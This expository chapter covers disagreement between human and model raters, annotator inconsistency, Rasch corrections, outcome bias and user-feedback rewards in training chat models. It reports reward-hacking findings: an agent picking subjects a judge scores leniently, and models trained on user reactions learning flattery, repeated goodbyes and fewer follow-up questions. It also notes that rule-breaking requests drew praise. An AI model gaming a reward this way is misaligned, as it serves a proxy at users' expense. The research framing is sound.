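A correlation between two raters' scores doesn't show whether they disagree because of severity, taste or carelessness. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, separated several of these influences in two large sets of ratings of managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates had rated each manager on three dimensions of performance, and the managers had also rated themselves. Having pairs of raters let the researchers distinguish what both bosses saw, for example, from what only one of them reported.

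| Source of variance in ratings | 2,350 managers | 2,142 managers |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's idiosyncratic tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The rater's level in the organization had a small effect on ratings by bosses and subordinates and none on ratings by peers. Differences between individual raters accounted for more than half the variance and were stable enough to distinguish from random error.

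Jackson and colleagues split the variance due to raters further. In one of their two samples, 244 supervisors at a British manufacturer rated 392 managers on four dimensions. Rater effects accounted for 70% of the variance in scores on single dimensions, and general performance accounted for 29%. When the researchers averaged each manager's scores into one, rater effects and general performance each accounted for about half. Depending on the level of averaging, supervisors' overall severity accounted for 17% to 22% of the variance, and a particular supervisor's view of a particular manager accounted for 26% to 34%.

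Differences in how managers did on one of the four dimensions compared with another accounted for at most 1.1% of the variance in this sample. Across both samples, dimension effects ranged from 1% to 11%. Raters therefore gave something close to one general opinion four times. AI developers who ask annotators for separate scores for helpfulness, accuracy and tone may get the same result, and can check by calculating how strongly each annotator's three scores correlate.

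### Bias or a different viewpoint

Suppose one supervisor mostly sees a sales assistant with customers, where she is excellent, and another mostly sees her managing stock, where she is careless. Their ratings differ, but both may be right. In 2000, Murphy and DeShon argued that there was no clear justification for treating all differences between raters as error. Schmidt and colleagues replied that researchers should do so when correcting for unreliability.

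In *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) argue against interpreting differences between raters as bias. In a typical example they give, 520 managers rated themselves and received ratings from a supervisor, a peer and a subordinate. Scores one person gave on different dimensions correlated at 0.81 on average, while scores different people gave on the same dimension correlated at only 0.18. Psychologists have usually interpreted this pattern as halo, but Lance and colleagues suggest that each rater may have formed a sound overall impression from a different part of the manager's behaviour.

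If the part of a rating specific to supervisors or peers is only bias, it should not correlate with independent measures of ability. Lance and colleagues describe a study of 261 US Air Force mechanics that tested this using mechanical aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were significant and in the predicted direction, and a study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties largely replicated the result. Among 440 participants in an executive MBA programme, the part specific to subordinates correlated most strongly with leadership skills, and the part specific to peers correlated most strongly with interpersonal skills.

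So disagreement between groups of raters contains some information about performance. It is less clear how much, because half the correlations in the original study were not significant. The tests also concern the viewpoints of groups. In Scullen and colleagues' data, these had only small effects, while individual raters had large ones. Lance and colleagues acknowledge that even two peers are not interchangeable.

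To estimate how much the answer matters, Jackson and colleagues borrowed a figure from assessment centres, where trained assessors rate each candidate on several work exercises. In those data, at least a third of the variance came from assessors distinguishing how a candidate did in different exercises. If a third of the rater-related variance in supervisors' ratings likewise reflects real differences between work settings, the reliability of the overall scores at the British manufacturer rises from 0.50 to about 0.67. Because the one-third figure comes from a different setting, this estimate is closer to an illustration than a measurement.

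The two supervisors disagreed because they saw different behaviour. Annotators of AI replies usually all read the same text, which should raise agreement. Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional estimate of about 0.80 for studies in which two raters watched the same worker at the same time. But annotators can still value different things. If the refund agent bluntly refuses an ineligible request, one annotator may find the reply honest and another rude. Correcting for every difference between annotators would remove that disagreement along with their errors.

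### What low agreement implies

Psychologists also disagree about what unreliable ratings mean for hiring tests. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, point out that a test taken before someone is hired cannot predict the quirks of a future supervisor. They estimate that only 20% to 30% of the variance in ratings is due to the person rated, and propose judging tests against a ceiling of 25% of the variance. Cognitive ability tests correlate at 0.32 with performance ratings in complex jobs, which accounts for 10% of the total variance but about 40% of what a test could predict if the ceiling is right.

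Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024) responded with *Same as it ever was*, subtitled a clarification on the sources of predictable variance. It cites both of the newer meta-analyses, which are hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 25%. If two direct supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.65, about 65% of the variance is common to both, and cognitive ability accounts for roughly 16% of that, instead of the 40% implied by a 25% ceiling. The data may explain some of the discrepancy, because the lower figures rely heavily on studies that collected ratings from several levels of an organization. Foster and colleagues note that the common variance may also include prejudices that supervisors share.

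A reward model's accuracy is limited in a similar way. Its input includes the reply but usually not the annotator's identity, so it cannot predict the part of the rating that depends on the annotator. A developer who finds that a reward model matches only 70% of annotators' choices needs to know what percentage any model could match without that information.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

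Agreement with annotators depends first on whether they agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of replies and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where their original preference had been slight. Someone who picks one reply with probability 0.8 each time will repeat their choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the two sessions were independent, even a perfect reward model could predict no more than about 80% of single choices. This estimate is rough because the study had only ten participants.

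Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations express no stable preference. They searched two public datasets for pairs of ratings that one annotator had given to nearly the same material. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, 20% of 683 pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful requests are, 29% of 281 pairs differed by more than 15 points when the same request was worded differently. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

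Ghafouri and colleagues connect contradictory ratings to survey research from 1964, in which Philip Converse found that many people answered political questions almost at random when asked again later. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes. An annotator who has to rate a greeting may have no opinion of it but must still enter a number. The researchers classified 25 of 44 contradictory ratings of identical replies in the PRISM dataset as non-attitudes, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They selected these cases for their contradictions, so the proportions do not describe annotations in general.

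These contradictions did not look random, so averaging over many annotators may not cancel them out. Annotators in the less consistent half of PluriHarms rated requests about 13 points less harmful than those in the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. A reward model trained on the filtered data would therefore learn a stricter standard. The paper also describes the 13 points as the shift in average ratings after filtering, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by only about half as much.

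The filtered verdicts are not necessarily correct. An annotator who rates almost everything 95 will look consistent whether or not the ratings are thoughtful, which may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They report that contradictions persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention is not the only cause. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of annotator.

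### Estimating an annotator's reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is without knowing the right answers. Its algorithm first guesses the true preference in each comparison from all the votes. It then measures how often each annotator matches these guesses, revises the guesses to give more weight to annotators who match often, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. An annotator's score is the chance of a match, averaged over three possible truths: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. Random answers would therefore score 0.33.

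The 227 annotators of MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons, had an average score of 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. In another dataset, HelpSteer2, scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each rating position in the record as one person, and a single score may therefore combine ratings from several people.

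Training models on the estimated preferences, with more weight on comparisons where reliable annotators agreed, had mixed results. With a common method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, it raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on a benchmark of difficult user questions from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Much of the effect may come from discarding doubtful comparisons, since the algorithm treated 29% of them as ties and left them out, up from 12%. Just removing the comparisons that annotators had marked as uncertain raised Llama's win rate to 45.2%.

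Reliability in this sense means agreement with other annotators, with more weight given to those who agree more with the rest. An annotator with unusual but stable values therefore gets a low score, as if those values were a bias, and has less influence on the trained model.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace annotators with language models, which cost less and don't get tired, but the models differ from one another too. *LLM Judges as Raters* audited 12 models, each of which scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below them. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change their correlation with human scores, so a developer who selects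 a judge by that correlation learns nothing about its severity.

The audit also covered 1,400 English essays that two trained people had both already marked. The two raters' average marks differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the human raters'.

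On the Brazilian essays, differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores. Another 14.3% came from models scoring particular essays higher or lower than their usual severity would explain, and 7.8% came from variation when the same model scored the same essay again. Repeated scoring reduces only the 7.8%, so it makes a judge more consistent without correcting the other two differences.

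Halo in model judges is harder to assess. The audit's planned comparison suggested that models showed at least as much halo as trained people, but the models had marked Brazilian essays and the people had marked English ones. In a later check, models and two people marked the same English essays on the same traits, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone person. The audit treats the question as unresolved, partly because the check came after the original result was known. It also found that asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the halo in a group of cheaper models.

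A judge's severity can change when its provider updates it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, and all five version changes in the audit produced detectable shifts. A developer who replaced the judge between two tests of an agent could mistake such a shift for a decline in the agent's performance. Calibrating each judge against 100 human-scored essays removed the average difference but reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160, so most of the error was not a constant offset.

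Not every study finds a difference in severity between human and machine raters. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a language model matched a human expert's overall severity in an English language arts assessment. Whether machines score higher or lower than people can also vary with the task. Eleven of the 12 essay judges gave lower scores than people did, but stricter raters of hate speech give higher scores. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine models rate social media comments with a questionnaire that thousands of people had already used. All nine were more likely than the median person to attribute hateful features to a comment.

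The models' thresholds also depended on things that should not matter. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly less likely to attribute hateful features to comments. All nine were more likely to do so for comments about Muslims than their general thresholds predicted. If a model like this judged an agent's replies during training, its severity would depend partly on each reply's subject. An agent able to choose its subject could then raise its reward by picking one that the model judges leniently.

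### The many-facet Rasch model

A constant difference in severity is easier to remove than halo or taste, because it affects all of a rater's scores in the same way. Educational researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to ratings of AI output. In its basic form,

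log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ(k)

where P(k) is the probability that a rater gives the score k. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives this score instead of the next lower one. On the right side:

- θ is the quality of the response.
- δ is the difficulty of the dimension, since raters may give high scores for clarity more freely than for accuracy.
- ρ is the severity of the rater.
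- τ(k) is the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k, since going from 4 to 5 may take more than going from 2 to 3.

All the terms use the same scale, and a total of 0 makes the two scores equally likely. The total sets the odds as the difference between two replies' scores does in the Bradley–Terry model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this form separately to human and model raters of summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater separate thresholds, which also reveal raters who avoid the ends of the rating scale.

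For a small example, suppose the refund shop's reviewers answer ten equally difficult yes-or-no questions about each reply. There is only one step and one level of difficulty, so δ and τ drop out. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, first answer the questions about the same set of replies. They disagree on 40 answers. Ana says yes and Ben says no on 30 of them, and the reverse happens on 10. Under the model, the quality of the replies cancels out of this ratio, so

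e^(ρ(Ben) − ρ(Ana)) ≈ 30 / 10 = 3

The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so Ben is 1.10 more severe than Ana. With their average severity set at zero, Ana's is −0.55 and Ben's is +0.55. Ana then reviews reply X alone, and Ben reviews reply Y alone.

| | Reviewer | Yes answers | Log-odds of yes | Reviewer's severity | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | Ana | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | −0.55 | 0.30 |
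| Reply Y | Ben | 5 of 10 | 0.00 | +0.55 | 0.55 |

X is better by the raw count, but after the correction, a reviewer of average severity would say yes to 57% of the questions about X and 63% of those about Y. Ten questions are far too few to trust this order, because the two estimates of quality differ by only 0.25 and each has a standard error of about 0.65.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries in an OpenAI study. Agreement was modest, ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was low partly because raters gave so many summaries the top score. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe.

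Correcting for rater severity changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries, but severity was not the only cause. A system trained on human feedback had already overtaken one trained on human-written summaries under a Rasch-type model without a severity term. The researchers also had to fit the model separately for each system because they could not estimate a single model with the system as a further term, which makes comparisons between systems less certain.

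### What the correction assumes

The model can separate a severe rater from a poor set of responses only if raters' assignments overlap. If Ana and Ben had never rated the same responses, and no third rater linked them, Ben's low scores could mean either that he was strict or that the responses he rated were bad. Collecting several ratings per response isn't enough if one group of raters handles one set of responses and a separate group handles the rest.

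Severity is also relative. The example set the average severity of Ana and Ben at zero, so it could not have shown whether both were too lenient. Detecting shared leniency requires an outside standard, such as the human reference scores in the essay audit.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lists further assumptions of the standard model: all raters are equally consistent, and each rater is equally severe towards every subject and throughout a series of ratings. In practice, raters may tire, adjust their standards, or judge a response by comparison with the previous one. The thresholds in Sachdeva and Boudol's study also violate the assumption of constant severity, because they varied with the group a comment was about.

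Mignemi and colleagues relax these assumptions by adding terms for a rater's particular bias towards each subject and for the effects of the previous subject and the position in the series. These terms require more data. If each annotator scores a reply only once, a bias towards that reply cannot be distinguished from random error.

Even the extended model assumes that all raters measure one underlying quality. If half the annotators value brevity and half value detail, a single θ describes neither group's ratings well. When the model fits poorly, Rasch researchers examine the questions, the raters or the idea of quality instead of adjusting the model until it fits.

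### Comparing two replies with the same rater

When one rater compares two replies, severity cancels without anyone having to estimate it, like any other influence that shifts both scores equally. For replies A and B,

(θ(A) − ρ) − (θ(B) − ρ) = θ(A) − θ(B)

When a reviewer chooses between two answers, harshness affects both equally and cancels out, but halo and taste can still affect the choice. Suppose a reviewer has to choose the more accurate of two explanations of the refund policy. Explanation A is curt and deserves a 4 for accuracy. Explanation B is warm but contains a mistake and deserves a 3. A harsh reviewer takes 1 point off both and unintentionally adds 1.5 to B for its warmth. The scores are then 3 for A and 3.5 for B, so the reviewer picks B, and a lenient reviewer with the same halo would pick it too. The agent can learn to be warm, so training on such choices will reward warmth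 in place of accuracy.

In Mignemi and colleagues' notation, η is a rater's particular severity towards one reply. Including it changes the difference to

θ(A) − θ(B) − (η(A) − η(B))

The last part, which may be large, disappears only if the rater is equally biased towards both replies. In Jackson and colleagues' data, supervisors' views of particular managers accounted for more variance than their overall severity did. In the essay audit, the two corresponding shares were similar, at 14.3% and 16.7%. If annotators behave like these raters, comparing replies removes only about 40% to 55% of the systematic differences between annotators. Averaging over many annotators reduces the effect of tastes that differ from person to person, but not the effect of a liking for warmth that nearly all of them share.

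## Judging by results, and the circumstances of users

A reviewer who reads the kettle conversation to the end learns that the refund never went out. This may lower her opinion of the agent's work, even though she can see that the payment provider was down and that the agent told the customer the truth. Psychologists call this outcome bias: judging a decision by its result when the result gives no further information about the decision's quality. Unlike severity and halo, which come from the rater, outcome bias lets luck in the attempt affect the rating. When customers rate their own conversations, the ratings also depend on what they decide to ask, when they react and what they count as a good answer.

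### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that a result can be fair evidence of a decision's quality, depending on what the judge already knows. The decision maker may have had information that the judge lacks, and a bad result suggests that this information gave reason to expect it. A judge who knows only the result can therefore reasonably suspect a bad decision. A result can also improve later decisions of the same kind, as when someone draws a card to learn about an unfamiliar deck. But if the judge knows everything that the decision maker knew, the result is no further evidence of how good the decision was.

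In the invented refund example, half of the agent's attempts are careful, and careful attempts succeed 65% of the time, compared with 45% for careless ones. A judge who knows only that a refund succeeded should put the chance that the agent was careful at 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.45), or 59%. If she also knows that the payment tool was faulty, the chance rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%, because careless attempts rarely succeed with a faulty tool. If she has read the whole conversation and seen how careful the agent was, the result should not change her opinion.

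A verifier that checks only whether the money went out is in the same position as the judge who knows only the result. An annotator with the full transcript knows much more, so she is biased if she still judges by the result, as someone without the transcript could reasonably do.

### Five experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey tested whether people count results they should ignore. Participants knew everything relevant that the decision maker knew, plus the result.

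In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 higher after a success. The researchers asked eight of the students whether results ought to count, and seven said no. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had given higher ratings after successes.

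The second experiment tested whether results bias ratings by drawing attention to particular arguments. A death on the operating table, for example, might draw attention to the risk of death as an argument against operating. Forty-one people rated similar decisions on a scale from −30 to 30, then rated the importance of the arguments on each side. Good results raised the ratings of the decisions by 3.5 to 5.0 points, depending on the kind of case. They changed the importance ratings only when a physician decided on surgery, so attention explains at most part of the bias.

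Medical decisions might involve facts that the descriptions left out, so the third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, 40 people rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received the same amount either way.

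Participants might also have thought that "quality of the decision" included its result. In the fourth experiment, 29 people rated a physician's decision and predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. They knew that someone else performed the surgery. Baron and Hershey excluded ratings from participants who thought results should count. Success still raised ratings of the decision by 2.9 points and of competence by 3.4.

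In the first four experiments, each participant rated the same decision with both results, which may have suggested to them that results mattered. In the fifth, each of 111 students saw only one version. They imagined another student choosing twice between two decks of cards, trying each deck once, with $20 for both of them whenever the card was red. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the mystery deck. Participants then said whether they would let that student choose for them again, and at what price.

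| Deck chosen first | Result of both draws | More willing than before | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | Won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery | Lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary | Won | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary | Lost | 2 | 8 | 16 |

When the student started with the mystery deck, the loser made the better decision. A red card from that deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to switch. The student switched in both versions, which made sense only after losing, yet participants had more confidence in the winner.

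Every participant whose background the paper describes was a student, and the cases were imaginary, so the experiments do not show how large the bias would be among trained annotators. They suggest that telling annotators to ignore the result would not be enough, since people who agreed with that rule still broke it.

### Outcome bias in the reward

The bias also appears when the judge can pay or punish someone for using an algorithm. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) reports an experiment in which one participant, the principal, left a risky investment to another, the agent, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalised the agent, either before or after learning the result. Results strongly influenced these judgments, whether the agent or the algorithm had made the decision. But the agents took similar risks and relied on the algorithm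 to a similar extent whether the principal judged them before or after learning the result.

An AI agent in training cannot disregard its rewards in this way, but outcome bias does not always change what it learns, because luck that is unrelated to its actions can average out. The agent does learn something different if reviewers react to bad results out of proportion to the harm. Suppose the refund agent can pay at once or wait a day for a fraud check. Paying at once is worth 1 more than waiting if the customer is honest and 20 less if the customer is a fraudster, and 2% of customers are fraudsters. On average, paying at once is better by 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58. If reviewers who learn of a fraud subtract 60 instead of 20, the average becomes −0.22, and the agent learns to make every customer wait.

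### Misplaced blame after a delayed score

When a long task ends in a single score, people also have to work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Each of 26 players played six games, commanding five aircraft with advice from two AI agents, one for defence and one for attack. In each game, players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and then saw a final score.

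Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence, and sending defensive aircraft late and gradually worked best. But after a bad score, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack, which affected the result much less. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong one of the two AI advisers.

The evidence for blame is indirect because it comes mainly from changes in strategy. A player who held back aircraft after a heavy loss may simply have become more cautious. The games also varied in difficulty, so some bad scores were partly due to a stronger opponent. Still, anyone who corrects a team of AI agents from one final score faces the same problem. If separate agents handled the policy check, the payment and the conversation, the shop could not tell from a customer's two-star rating which agent to retrain.

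### Four faults in users' reactions

Unlike paid annotators, who rate what the developer gives them, users react only when they feel like it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such reactions to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both predictions largely agreed with Meta's main reward model, which it had trained on annotators' preferences. But the team found four faults that made the predictions unsuitable as direct rewards.

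| Fault | Pattern in the data | What a reward model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer | To score wordy answers above useful questions |
| Endings | Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common | To score flattery highly |
| Differing base rates | The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images | To recognise the use instead of judging the reply |
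| Earlier turns | Signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation help predict the next reaction | To score the earlier conversation instead of the latest reply |

These faults affect training differently. The type of use and the earlier turns are the same for every possible reply to a given message. If they add a constant to the predicted score, group-relative training removes it by comparing those replies with each other. But the agent can choose whether to ask a question or say goodbye, so this comparison doesn't remove the rewards for avoiding questions and adding farewells.

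Differing base rates can still make a reward model look better than it is. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to 4% of role-play replies and 1% of image replies, and that the two uses are equally common. A model that recognised only the type of use would rank a reply with a thumbs-up above one without one 65% of the time, counting ties as half. But it would do no better than chance at choosing between two replies to the same message, which is what training needs.

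Earlier turns can also influence the agent without going through the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not earn reward. The chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the conversation history, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier messages.

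### What Meta did after a failed version

The twelfth version of Meta's chat model showed the danger of pursuing a learned reward too far. Nie and colleagues tracked how often reward models preferred a new version's replies to those of the previous version. They preferred the twelfth version's replies 70.7% of the time on the measure based on user conversations, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% of the time on the measure based on internal conversations. In a live test, active users engaged 2.9% less, and the share of users who engaged hardly changed.

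Nie and colleagues do not state how much of this version's reward came from thumbs-up or continuation predictions, so it is unclear how much those signals contributed to the failure. They cite the failure, along with the four faults, as their reason for not using the signals as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

Instead, they used the predictions as additional scores in rejection sampling, where a model writes several replies to a message and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one if it is good enough. The chat model then trains on the selected replies. The team also set a limit of 65% on how often a reward model should prefer a new version, with 60% as the ideal. The next three versions again showed a positive trend in engagement, although other parts of the process had changed too.

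A single round of rejection sampling limits the effect of a faulty score. If a model ends one reply in 1,000 with an unnecessary farewell, picking the best of four replies can raise that rate to at most about four in 1,000. Repeating the process can raise it further, so the safety depends on limiting the optimization.

Engagement is itself only a proxy for the quality of the model's responses. Someone may keep chatting because they enjoy the conversation, or because the model has not answered their question.

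### Training on Love reactions

Another Meta team did train on user reactions and measured gains. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the Love reaction, a heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested the resulting chat models with randomly selected users, collecting at least a million messages per model.

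| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain raises Love reactions from 10 to about 13 per 10,000 replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation treats every message as independent, but the test assigned models by user and one user may send many messages.

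The side effects match two of the faults that Nie and colleagues later described. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction, because users often reacted at the end of a conversation. The model with the highest Love weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both Love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. They learned from the best of four replies each time, over about 10,000 training steps, so selection alone did not prevent these habits.

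Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlated with users returning to the service. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's share of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This does not show that causing more reactions makes people return, since people who already like the service may both react more and return more. Before anyone trained on the reward model, its average score predicted changes in the rate of Love reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier chat models. The developers could use the score to compare finished models with less risk than using it as a reward, because a finished model cannot adapt to it.

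### Feedback in users' own words

Users also comment on replies in their next message, with praise such as "great job" or a request for a correction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two public collections of conversations and found that this feedback partly reflected the user and the request. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one, many of these messages came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it for complying, so training on praise alone could reward harmful replies. In the other, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests. The meaning of praise therefore depended on who was using the system and why.

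Complaints can be more informative because they may describe what was wrong with the reply. When Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to produce better training examples, the trained model improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such disappointing results come partly from the judges. They asked a large and a small model to revise replies from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the small model in 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint solved the problem, a model judge comparing the two revisions chose the right one in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

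The experiment tested revisions, not training. Its success rates for real conversations are uncertain because the automatic check for whether a problem was solved agreed only weakly with human annotators. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half the complaints because those complaints expressed needs that would not apply to other users. For example, a request to make a pasta recipe vegan does not mean that the original recipe was bad. After this filtering, complaints can provide information about conduct that a thumbs-down does not.

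### When users write the prompts they rate

Users influence preference data even when they compare two replies side by side. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the people who score the replies often wrote the prompts too. For example, medical experts tend to ask specialised questions and may also prefer technical answers. Their expertise is then a confounder, because it affects both their prompts and their ratings. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, even though a patient who asked the same question would want plain language.

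If an annoying topic lowers both replies' scores equally, its effect cancels out of a comparison, as a rater's severity does. But the comparison is still affected by interactions, in which the prompt changes the value of one reply more than the other's. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect such interactions to be common. For example, the best summary is more concise than the best piece of creative writing. A reward model can learn this because its input includes the prompt. Interactions that depend on something about the user that is missing from the input are harder to learn.

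Suppose the refund shop serves both businesses and private customers. Of the business customers, 80% prefer a brief reply to a detailed one, compared with 30% of private customers, and businesses send 90% of the questions about invoices. Brief replies then win 75% of the comparisons on invoice questions, and the reward model learns to score them higher. If the shop later starts sending invoices to private customers, who soon ask 90% of these questions, only 35% of the people asking will prefer a brief reply. More of the old data would not reveal the mistake, as with other logs in which circumstances and actions are correlated.

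### An experiment with prompts and objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The first group mostly wrote requests for assistance, and the second wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. They used a version of the dataset expanded with artificial labels, so that each pair of replies had a preferred reply under each objective.

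The researchers created six training sets that differed in ρ, the probability that a prompt's type matched the objective of the person judging it. At ρ = 0.5 the two were unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always matched, as in the original data. The reward models received the objective for each judgment. The researchers tested these models on new examples, including mismatched ones, such as a request for assistance that someone judged for harmlessness.

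At ρ = 1, the reward models did well on matching examples, but their accuracy on mismatched ones was just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their training data never included the same type of prompt judged by both objectives, so they could not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the objective. Accuracy on mismatched examples improved as ρ fell.

The reward model's design also affected the results. The simplest version took the objective as part of its input. A second version processed the text in the same way for both objectives but had a separate final part for scoring each objective, and it worked significantly better. A third version added a small network trained to predict the objective from the processed text, while the rest of the model was trained to make that prediction fail. This discouraged the model from relying on the type of prompt and improved accuracy further,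 especially when ρ was high. None of the designs solved the problem at ρ = 1.

The problem is usually harder than in the experiment. Developers rarely know a user's objective, so they usually cannot give it to the reward model or check how often it matches the type of prompt.

### Causal reward models

Causal reward models are meant to score replies by the features that make them better and to ignore features that only tend to accompany good replies. Ordinary reward models can confuse the two. In a separate experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made the true reward depend on how truthful a reply was and how well it followed instructions. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, the reward model was right on 67.6% of similar examples, but only 57.8% of examples from data where the correlation was negative. When the qualities were uncorrelated in training, it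 was right on 69.3% and 64.5%, respectively.

One remedy is to create examples in which only one feature changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers to make one quality better or worse. It also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, which trains the reward model not to reward style alone. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

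The method assumes that the language model lists the right qualities and that its rewrites leave everything else nearly unchanged. It also assumes that the relationship between those qualities and the true reward would stay the same with different annotators. That assumption does not hold for the medical experts and the patients, who want different things from the same answer.

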